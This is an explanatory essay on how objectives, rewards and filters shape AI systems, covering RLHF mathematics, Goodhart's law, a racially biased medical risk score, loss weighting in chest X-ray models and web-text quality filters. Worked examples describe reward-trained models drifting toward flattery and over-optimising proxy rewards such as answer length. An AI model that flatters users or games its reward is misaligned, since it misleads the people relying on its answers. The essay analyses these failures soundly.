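# Who chooses what an AI system measures, and how the choice shapes what the system does

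## How a chosen metric changes what a model produces

Developers write few of a modern AI system's behaviours by hand. Instead, they choose the examples it learns from, the metric used to score its output, and which of several finished versions to keep. A chatbot company, for example, can reward the answers that users like or the answers that experts judge correct. Systems trained on the same data will behave differently depending on which answers the company rewards.

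An *objective* is the quantity that training pushes up or down. A *metric* is any number that people use to judge outputs or models, whether or not training acts on it directly. Developers cannot directly measure much of what they care about, such as helpfulness, honesty and good judgement, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real one. In *Learning by Design*, Enni and Assent (2021) list the optimisation objective among eight design choices behind any machine-learning model and frame it as the question "How are competing models compared?" Whoever answers that question decides which of many possible models counts as a success. Enni and Assent warn that if the objective omits an important goal, the model may fail to meet it.

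Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a good example of how a metric shapes output because developers build them in several stages and use a measure at each. The model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another.

### The stages and their measures

| Stage | What happens | Measure | Who usually sets it |
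|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Developers keep part of the raw text and discard the rest | A quality score for each document, with a cut-off | Data researchers |
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict the next token in the kept text | Cross-entropy loss | Research engineers, who mostly adopt the field's standard formula |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | The model learns from chosen example answers | The same loss, on the chosen answers | The post-training team and whoever writes or picks the examples |
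| Reinforcement learning (RL) | The model writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely | A reward, from a model of human preferences or an automated grader | Post-training researchers and the authors of rating guidelines |
| Release gate | The company decides whether to launch a version | Benchmarks, user experiments, safety tests | Research and product managers, up to the executives |

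The last column is a rough guide, because job titles and the division of work differ between firms, and the person who sets a number may not be the one answerable for it. Outsiders also see little of the early stages. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* that few organisations can afford large experiments on data selection, and that many of those with the money to run them do not share what they learn.

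### Filtering and prediction

Pre-training text comes largely from the web. Albalak and colleagues found that Common Crawl, the usual source, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023, far more than anyone can read. Their survey divides every selection method into a *utility function*, which gives each document a number, and a *selection mechanism*, which turns the number into a decision. For example, the utility function might estimate the probability that a page is a Wikipedia article, and the mechanism might keep every page above 0.9. The function, the mechanism and the threshold are all choices.

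A filter reweights text by its chance of passing. If documents of type x make up a share p_raw(x) of the raw collection, and a fraction a(x) of them pass, then

p_kept(x) = p_raw(x)·a(x) / A,

where A is the fraction of the whole collection that passes. Suppose that 70% of the web pages assessing business plans are favourable and 30% are critical. Suppose also that a filter for polished prose passes 90% of the favourable pages, many of them press releases, and 30% of the critical ones, many of them forum posts. The kept text is then 87.5% favourable. Nobody decided to remove criticism. Somebody decided to reward polish.

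Pre-training takes the kept text as given. Its loss function, which measures how bad each error is, is called *cross-entropy loss*. For each token in the text, the loss is −log p(next token), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is near zero when the model is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. Suppose that in the kept text the words "the plan is" are followed by "promising" 87.5% of the time and by "flawed" 12.5% of the time. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.38. A model that still has the raw web's probabilities of 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.46, and one that is 99% sure of "promising" has the highest loss of the three, 0.58.

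A model therefore gets the best available score by matching the text's own proportions. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, explains why for fine-tuning, and the algebra is the same in pre-training. The average loss is the sum of the text's inherent unpredictability, which no model can reduce, and the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the text's distribution and the model's. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

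Matching the whole corpus is an odd goal for an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. Supervised fine-tuning is the first correction. It applies the same formula to a much smaller set of question-and-answer pairs that somebody wrote or picked, so only the choice of examples determines which answers the model learns to favor.

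### Reward, preference and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A reward function r gives each answer y a number r(y), and training shifts probability towards the answers with high numbers. The number may come from an automated check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from people. Fan notes that the mathematics is the same in both cases.

People seldom score answers one at a time. Developers more often show a rater two answers and ask which is better, since such judgements, as Rafailov and colleagues remark, are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model* of paired comparisons. It dates from 1952, and recent work such as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still builds on it. The model assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that

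P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters. A gap of zero means raters choose each answer half the time, a gap of one means they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of two means 88%. Developers then train a *reward model*, a second network that reads an answer and outputs a score, so that its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

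A 73% preference for A produces a reward gap of one whether every rater wavers or 73% of raters always choose A and the rest never do. The minority's view makes the gap smaller, but the single number doesn't show whether a consistent minority exists. Disagreement of this size is common. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known studies in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. The paper also lists choices that shape a reward model before any training begins, including how the data is selected, how the guidelines are worded, who the annotators are and what they are paid.

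Suppose now that training simply maximised the average reward. The best policy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because average reward puts no value on variety. In practice it shows up as repetitive, less fluent text. The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. Training then maximises

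(average reward) − β × KL(new model, old model),

where the old model is normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The coefficient β (beta) is an exchange rate between reward and distance. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one, while a small β lets the reward dominate.

This objective has an exact solution. Fan derives it by setting the slope of the objective to zero while requiring that the probabilities add up to one. The result is

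p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Here p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "in proportion to", so the values are divided by their total to make them sum to 100%. As with the filter, each old probability is multiplied by a weight that depends on the measure.

### A worked example

A user asks a model what it thinks of a business plan. Before reinforcement learning, the model gives a flattering answer 20% of the time, a balanced one 50%, blunt criticism 25% and a hostile reply 5%. Two teams train this model with β = 1 but different rewards.

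| Answer | Before | Reward, team one | After | Reward, team two | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 20% | 2 | 47.6% | 0 | 8.9% |
| Balance | 50% | 1 | 43.8% | 1 | 60.2% |
| Blunt criticism | 25% | 0 | 8.1% | 1 | 30.1% |
| Hostility | 5% | −1 | 0.6% | −1 | 0.8% |

Team one's flattery has a weight of exp(2), or about 7.39, and 0.20 × 7.39 is 1.48. The other three products are 1.36, 0.25 and 0.02, which brings the total to 3.11. Flattery's share is therefore 1.48 divided by 3.11, or 47.6%. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 2.72.

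Team one's rewards are what a Bradley–Terry model would recover if raters preferred flattery to balance 73% of the time, and balance to blunt criticism equally often. Raters could choose this way without thinking that flattery is right. Team two's rewards could come from guidelines under which accurate criticism counts as much as balance. Both teams' models are hostile less than 1% of the time, so both would pass a test that checked only for rudeness, yet team one's model flatters more than five times as often as team two's.

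The penalty explains why team one's model does not flatter every time. Pure flattery would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39, which is worse than the 0.85 from leaving the model unchanged. The mixture in the table nets 1.13, the highest value possible. The setting of β matters here about as much as the reward. Halving β to 0.5 raises flattery to 73%, while doubling it to 2 lowers flattery to 33%.

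If a fifth answer checked the plan's figures against real market data but the old model never produced it, even a reward of 100 would leave its new probability at zero, because that probability is proportional to 0 × exp(100). Under this formula, no reward can make the new model produce an answer that the old model never does, and Fan's proof includes the matching assumption that the old model gives some probability to everything the new one produces. Real language models rarely assign an exact zero, but very small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. An answer that turns up once in a million tries would need a reward of about 15, on a scale where flattery gets 2, to reach half of all answers. Training would also have to sample it at least once before anything could score it. This is one practical reason for doing supervised fine-tuning first, because it makes the wanted answers likely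 enough to be sampled and rewarded.

### Choosing the best of several

Developers can also apply a reward without retraining the model. In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n answers to the same question, the reward function scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities when no two answers tie. The chance that the user sees answer y is the chance that all n answers score no higher than y, minus the chance that all n score lower than y.

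Team one's rewards have no ties, so the rule applies. With n = 4, flattery wins unless all four draws are something else, so its chance is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Balance wins 40% of the time and blunt criticism less than 1%. With n = 16, flattery's chance rises to 97%. There is no β here, so n controls the tradeoff between reward and drift from the original model, and raising it increases both.

Best-of-n and the exponential formula push in the same direction but by different amounts. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so raising flattery's reward from 2 to 20 would not change these percentages, whereas under the exponential formula flattery's share would rise to nearly 100%. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) confirms that for a fixed n there is no general guarantee that best-of-n comes close to the KL-penalised optimum.

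A release gate applies the same selection to whole versions of the model instead of single answers. The company ranks the versions by its chosen evaluations and launches a winner. As with the answers, the company can only get qualities that at least one version already has, and any quality the evaluations don't cover doesn't affect the ranking.

### Goodhart's law

These effects can do harm because the measure is not the same as the goal. The standard warning is *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reformulated and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized. The adage does not distinguish between failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

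Sometimes the proxy is a bad measure of the goal. If the goal is sound advice but raters reward flattery, team one's model gets worse from the first step of training. A higher β slows the decline but doesn't reverse it, so the team can only fix the problem by choosing a different measure.

A good proxy can also fail when training optimizes for it too strongly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may well be better, so a reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces answers far longer than any the raters compared, and the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps. The researchers, then at OpenAI, had seen models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

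"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) measured what happens when language models are optimised for an imperfect proxy of human judgement. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against these smaller models. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score from the smaller models kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the true score followed the curve d·(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at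 twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons weakened the effect. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance and acted much like stopping early, though the paper cautions that this result may depend on the settings used.

The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, and its "truth" was a neural network, so the constants will not carry over to current systems. The paper acknowledges that the experiment also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want. The rise and fall is still a useful finding, because it means that a proxy can pass every check at the start of training and mislead later.

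Selection on noise is a milder problem. It occurs when the proxy is the true quality plus random error, so whoever picks the top scorer picks partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height correlates only loosely with ability, so the team will stand out more for height than for ability. Gao and colleagues show that, for well-behaved errors, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is the variance of the quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, a model version that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. Choosing it is still an improvement, but a smaller one than the score suggests. The remedy is to measure more or adjust the top score downward.

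That reassurance depends on the errors staying moderate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that over-optimising a measure can be either useless for the goal (their *weak* Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the *strong* version), depending on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. This makes choosing a metric difficult, because the tail is harder to estimate from a sample than the average error.

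### Where the selection picture stops

The exponential formula describes a target that real training only approaches. Fan notes that the algorithms in use optimise substitutes for the exact objective, and Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, whatever its parameters. A model can therefore miss the target its developers set, which is a separate failure from setting the wrong target.

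A more serious limit is that the formula treats each question and each answer separately, with its own probability for each answer. A neural network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so adjusting it for one question changes its answers to others. Developers rely on this because no company can write or score an answer to every question a user might ask, and post-training would be nearly useless if its effects didn't generalise. Rafailov and colleagues note that models fine-tuned on a set of instructions also get better at following instructions outside that set.

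That evidence concerns example answers, but rewards change the same parameters, and researchers have documented rewards whose effects spread well beyond the rewarded tasks. Team one scored answers about business plans. Its model may now also flatter people who ask about their poems or their symptoms, though no rater compared two such answers. Nobody can calculate this from the table of rewards, so the team would have to think to test the trained model on poems and symptoms.

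## Choosing the target and the loss in two medical systems

The effect of a measure is easiest to see in a system that predicts a single number. Its developers choose a *target variable* (what they train the model to predict) and a loss function. A US risk score shows what can go wrong in choosing the target, and an experiment on chest X-rays does the same for the loss function.

### A risk score that predicted spending

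Many US health systems run care-management programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complex illnesses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

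The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, target and scores of the one they studied, and could link them to the hospital's health records. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, covered insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white.

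At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients.

The score nevertheless predicted spending accurately. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The racial gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on the likely reasons, including poorer access to transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and lower trust in the health system. A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore understate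 how ill Black patients are, even if race is not one of its inputs.

### What a different target changes

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a list with no gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a new algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was meant to predict.

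A separate experiment tested the effect of changing the target. The researchers trained three models in the same way on the hospital's data, each with a different target, and tested them on patients left out of training. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
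|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, but those selected accounted for about a quarter less spending. Whether that is a loss depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that such programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, increase spending on primary care and help at home, and do not reduce spending overall. If they are right, total cost was a poor target even for a health system whose main aim was to save money.

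Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but their decisions changed the share of Black patients little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%.

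### Why the developer chose cost, and what it did next

The developer chose to predict cost. The *Science* article does not name the company, but Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* named the product as Impact Pro.

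Cost was convenient because insurers already record it. Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate Finance Committee that health datasets contain no variable called "future health needs", so developers predicted something the datasets did contain. The choice was also defensible, because sicker patients do cost more on average and the programme was partly meant to save money. The rest of the industry worked the same way. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A developer that had switched to predicting illness would probably have scored worse in that comparison.

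Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced its target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This trial used existing data. The article describes an unpaid collaboration and the hope of including the improvements in a later version, but it doesn't show that any patient's care changed.

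UnitedHealth publicly said the research had validated that its model was "highly predictive of cost", and stressed that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered most. The model does predict cost well, but that doesn't answer the criticism, and the enrolment figures weaken the claim about doctors, at least for this hospital. Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at IDC Health Insights, told Fierce Healthcare that the study covered a single medical centre and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how it was used. The manufacturer replicated the result nationally, so a purely local explanation is unlikely. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

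Later researchers have used the case to study proxy targets in general. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that when a model is trained on a proxy, adding an input can worsen its predictions of the true target. Developers often include every input they have because they assume extra information can't hurt. The paper's main example is policing, where arrests stand in for crime, but the argument also applies to medicine. Suppose two patients spent the same amount last year and one of them lives beside a specialist clinic. Easy access tends to raise spending, so that patient was probably less ill than the other but may well spend more next year. Adding the address therefore improves the prediction of cost but worsens the prediction of illness.

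Their rule is to leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. More inputs generally help if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. The rule is hard to apply because developers usually use a proxy because they can't observe the true outcome, so they have to rely on assumptions about how the proxy arose.

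*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a metric called AEquity on the same three targets as in the table above. It reports that 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased target. A developer could use such a test to catch a biased target early, but the test can only compare outcomes that somebody has recorded.

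### Unequal errors and the decision threshold

Even with a sensible target, a developer can go wrong in how the loss weights errors. When a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, a false alarm inconveniences a healthy patient, while a missed case can be fatal. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens if a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

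Let q be the probability that the patient has pneumonia, and set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the cost of a miss at 99. Flagging the patient has an expected cost of 1 − q, because it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Dismissing the patient has an expected cost of 99q. Flagging is cheaper whenever 99q is greater than 1 − q, which means whenever q is above 1%. In general,

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

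| Probability of pneumonia (q) | Cost of dismissing | Cost of flagging | Better decision | Output after weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 0.995 | Dismiss | 33% |
| 3% | 2.97 | 0.97 | Flag | 75% |
| 40% | 39.6 | 0.6 | Flag | 99% |

An engineer who used the ordinary 50% cut-off on q would dismiss all three patients, including the one with a 40% chance of pneumonia. To avoid this, the engineer can either train the model with the usual cross-entropy loss and apply the 1% threshold afterwards, or make missed pneumonia count more during training by multiplying the loss on every pneumonia image by 99.

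The last column of the table shows what the second method does. A model with the weighted loss gets its best score by exaggerating the probability of pneumonia, and its ideal output is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

When q is 1%, this comes to exactly 50%, so an ordinary 50% cut-off on the exaggerated outputs makes the same decisions as a 1% cut-off on the true probabilities. Engineers use weighting because it corrects the model's decisions. Many also use it to compensate for a disease being rare in the training data.

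### How weighting can reduce what a model learns

The two methods are equivalent only if both models learn equally well to tell one X-ray from another. Autor and colleagues argue that they may not, because the loss also guides learning. Training adjusts a network's parameters by following the slope of the loss, so it pushes the network strongly towards detecting a feature of an image if that would lower the loss a lot, and weakly if the loss would hardly change. They call this the model's incentive to learn, a term borrowed from economics that doesn't imply the model wants anything.

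Suppose half of a group of X-rays show pneumonia, but the model cannot yet tell which ones, and that a visible feature would split the X-rays into two equal groups, with pneumonia in 80% of one and 20% of the other. With the ordinary loss, when the model learns the feature, its outputs move from 50% for every X-ray to 80% for the first group and 20% for the second, and the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.500.

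With 99-to-1 weights, the best output before the model learns the feature is a 99% probability of pneumonia. After the model learns it, the best outputs are 99.7% for one group and 96% for the other. If the weights are scaled to average one, the loss falls only from 0.056 to 0.048. This is less than a twentieth of the reduction with equal weights, because a model that calls almost everything pneumonia already has a low weighted loss.

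Multiplying both weights by a large number would not restore the incentive. Autor and colleagues explain that engineers would in practice offset the larger loss by reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

### The X-ray experiment

To test the argument, the researchers used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays. They kept the 91,324 images with a single label, either one disease or "No Finding", and used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. They trained a 121-layer neural network, of a kind used in earlier work on the same images, five times with 99-to-1 weights on pneumonia and five times without weights. For the unweighted models, they then multiplied each class's probability by its weight and rescaled the results to add up to one, which extends the formula above to more than two classes.

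The researchers scored both sets of models on the weighted loss, where lower is better, and on classification utility, which credits each correct diagnosis according to its weight, so higher is better. They repeated the comparison for other diseases and for two standard sets of everyday photographs, in which they put the extra weight on cats and maple trees. The table gives averages over five runs.

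| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a lung opacity) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
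| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

For pneumonia, training without the weights and applying them afterwards gave a 7% lower loss and 5.8% higher utility than training with them. The weighted models had a higher loss even though they were trained to minimise it. The worst of the five unweighted runs had a lower loss than the best weighted run, and the advantage held throughout training. For cardiomegaly and infiltration, the lower loss did not raise average utility. Better probabilities help only if they change some patients' diagnoses.

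Engineers still have to account for the costs at some point. When the researchers left the unweighted pneumonia models' outputs unadjusted, those models did worse on the weighted loss than the models with weighted training. In these tests, accounting for the costs after training worked better than doing so during training.

The measurements are more certain than the explanation for them. According to the paper, weighting increases the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so the model probably gave many images a probability near zero, where the half-and-half example above is a poor guide. The effect also varies with the task: three of the same researchers found a much smaller difference in earlier work on detecting pneumonia alone. An engineer with a new dataset would do better to train both ways and compare the results than to assume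 that the 7% will carry over.

Applying the costs afterwards also lets the model's users change them without retraining. A hospital that considers a miss only 19 times as bad as a false alarm can raise the threshold to 5%, and it will no longer flag the patient with a 3% risk. This works only if the probabilities are accurate at the low end. If the model reports 3% for patients whose true risk is 0.3%, a 1% threshold will flag them wrongly.

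### Two faults with different remedies

The developer of the risk score chose the wrong thing to predict, while the engineers of the weighted X-ray models chose a sensible target but weighted the errors at the wrong stage. Testing the risk score against spending would have revealed nothing wrong, because Goodhart's law applied to the choice of spending as a proxy, not to how well the score predicted it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had records of patients' health. The weakness of the weighted X-ray models does show up in their own training measure, but only when they are compared with a model trained without the weights.

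Adjusting the outputs afterwards helped the X-ray model but would not have fixed the risk score. If a hospital lowered the cut-off from the 97th percentile to the 90th, it would admit more patients but rank them in the same order, and Black patients would still have to be sicker than white patients to get the same rank. To correct the ranking, someone has to decide what "need" means and find data that record it.

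The X-ray researchers did not have to answer that question because their dataset came with a diagnosis for each image. But those labels were synthetic, so even the better model learned to predict a proxy for the patient's disease.

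## Filters that decide which web text a model learns from

No dataset records how much each web page would improve a language model, so engineers who filter web text have nothing like the patient health records against which Obermeyer and colleagues could check the risk score. Instead, they pick some text they consider good and train a *quality classifier*, a small model that estimates how closely any other page resembles it.

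To build a classifier that filters web text, engineers usually gather examples of good text and a similar number of random web pages, which count as bad only because nobody picked them. The classifier learns to distinguish the two groups and then scores every page in the collection. Engineers keep the pages that score above a cut-off. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues at Apple (2025) set the cut-off to keep roughly 10%, so that enough text remained to train on. A classifier has to use little compute per page because it runs on billions of them, so many classifiers use only words and short word sequences. Such a filter can detect that a page reads like an encyclopedia without detecting whether it is accurate.

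### GPT-3's filter

OpenAI's GPT-3 is an early example. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the company started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. It filtered the text with a logistic regression classifier, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted evidence from the words on a page. The classifier's examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection OpenAI had made for GPT-2.

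WebText ties the filter to the discussion site Reddit. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains that WebText consisted of pages outside Wikipedia linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. Reddit's voters therefore helped to define good text for GPT-3, although nobody had asked them to judge writing. Their votes also shaped the training data directly, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an expanded WebText as well. Training went through that text 2.9 times on average but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

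GPT-3's filter had no fixed cut-off. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly gives small values and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − score. The chance of keeping a page works out as

P(keep) = 1 / (2 − score)^α,

where α (alpha) controls how strict the filter is. OpenAI set it to 9. A page with a score of 1 always survives, a page with 0.9 survives 42% of the time, a page with 0.5 survives 2.6% of the time, and a page with 0 about once in 500. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open dataset built with the same rule and a different classifier, reports that α = 9 would have kept 6% of the text and α = 3 kept 24%. Its builders chose 3 because that gave them the amount of text they needed.

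### Whose writing scores well

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues studied whose writing this filter favors. OpenAI had not released the filter, so they rebuilt it from the published description, using open substitutes for the reference text. Their version distinguished reference text from random web pages with 91.7% accuracy.

Web pages seldom reveal much about their authors, but a school newspaper comes from a known place. The researchers collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high schools published between 2010 and 2019, and matched the schools to census and education data. The sample is not representative, since it covers only schools that used a particular website template and kept their archives online.

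Articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools, or from urban areas with expensive homes and many college graduates. Each effect is modest once the regression accounts for the others. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores were one point higher for each doubling of home values, and one point higher for each increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. They were about 7 points higher in entirely urban counties than in entirely rural ones. But these advantages tend to occur together. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between a school in an urban area where 70% of adults have degrees and one in a rural area where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

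Even so, a gap of 12 points could matter under GPT-3's rule. A page that scores 0.32 has a 0.94% chance of survival, almost twice the 0.50% chance of a page that scores 0.20. (Gururangan and colleagues compared scores, not survival rates, so this is only an illustration.)

Subject and style could change a score much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised it by 9.

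The researchers also compared the filter with other standards of good writing:

- **Factual accuracy.** Articles from news outlets with a good record for factual accuracy scored no higher than articles from outlets with a poor one. The comparison covered about 17,600 articles and found no statistically significant difference.
- **Literary acclaim.** Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, nonfiction and longer fiction did well. The filter ranked poetry and plays below even fan fiction.
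- **Exam marks.** In 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more. Essays about whether advertisements oversell products scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience.

These results follow from the choice of reference text. The filter measured resemblance to news, encyclopedias and books. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the GPT-3 paper called such text "high-quality" without precisely defining the term.

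Some developers avoided classifiers. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, cites earlier arguments against them and relies on simple rules, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. Much of the later work does use classifiers.

### FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues replaced the reference text with a written description of what they wanted. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and they started from FineWeb, their own collection of 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, score 460,000 pages for educational value. The prompt adds up to five points:

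| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| Second | Some educational content, though it may be superficial or disorganised |
| Third | Coherent text, fit for educational use, that introduces key ideas from school curricula |
| Fourth | Clear, highly useful material for grade school or below, like a textbook chapter |
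| Fifth | Outstanding teaching material for that age, with detailed reasoning and nothing complex or off-topic |

The researchers aimed the prompt at young pupils on purpose, to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

They then trained a small model on 410,000 of Llama's scores and used it to rate all of FineWeb. On the other 50,000 pages, with a cut-off of 3 points, the small model had an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of good pages a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right. But the test treated Llama's scores as the correct answers and used no ratings from teachers, so the 82% measures agreement with Llama.

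A cut-off of 3 kept 1.3 trillion tokens, just under 9% of FineWeb. A cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, or 36%, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The filter also changed the mix of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, law, film and travel.

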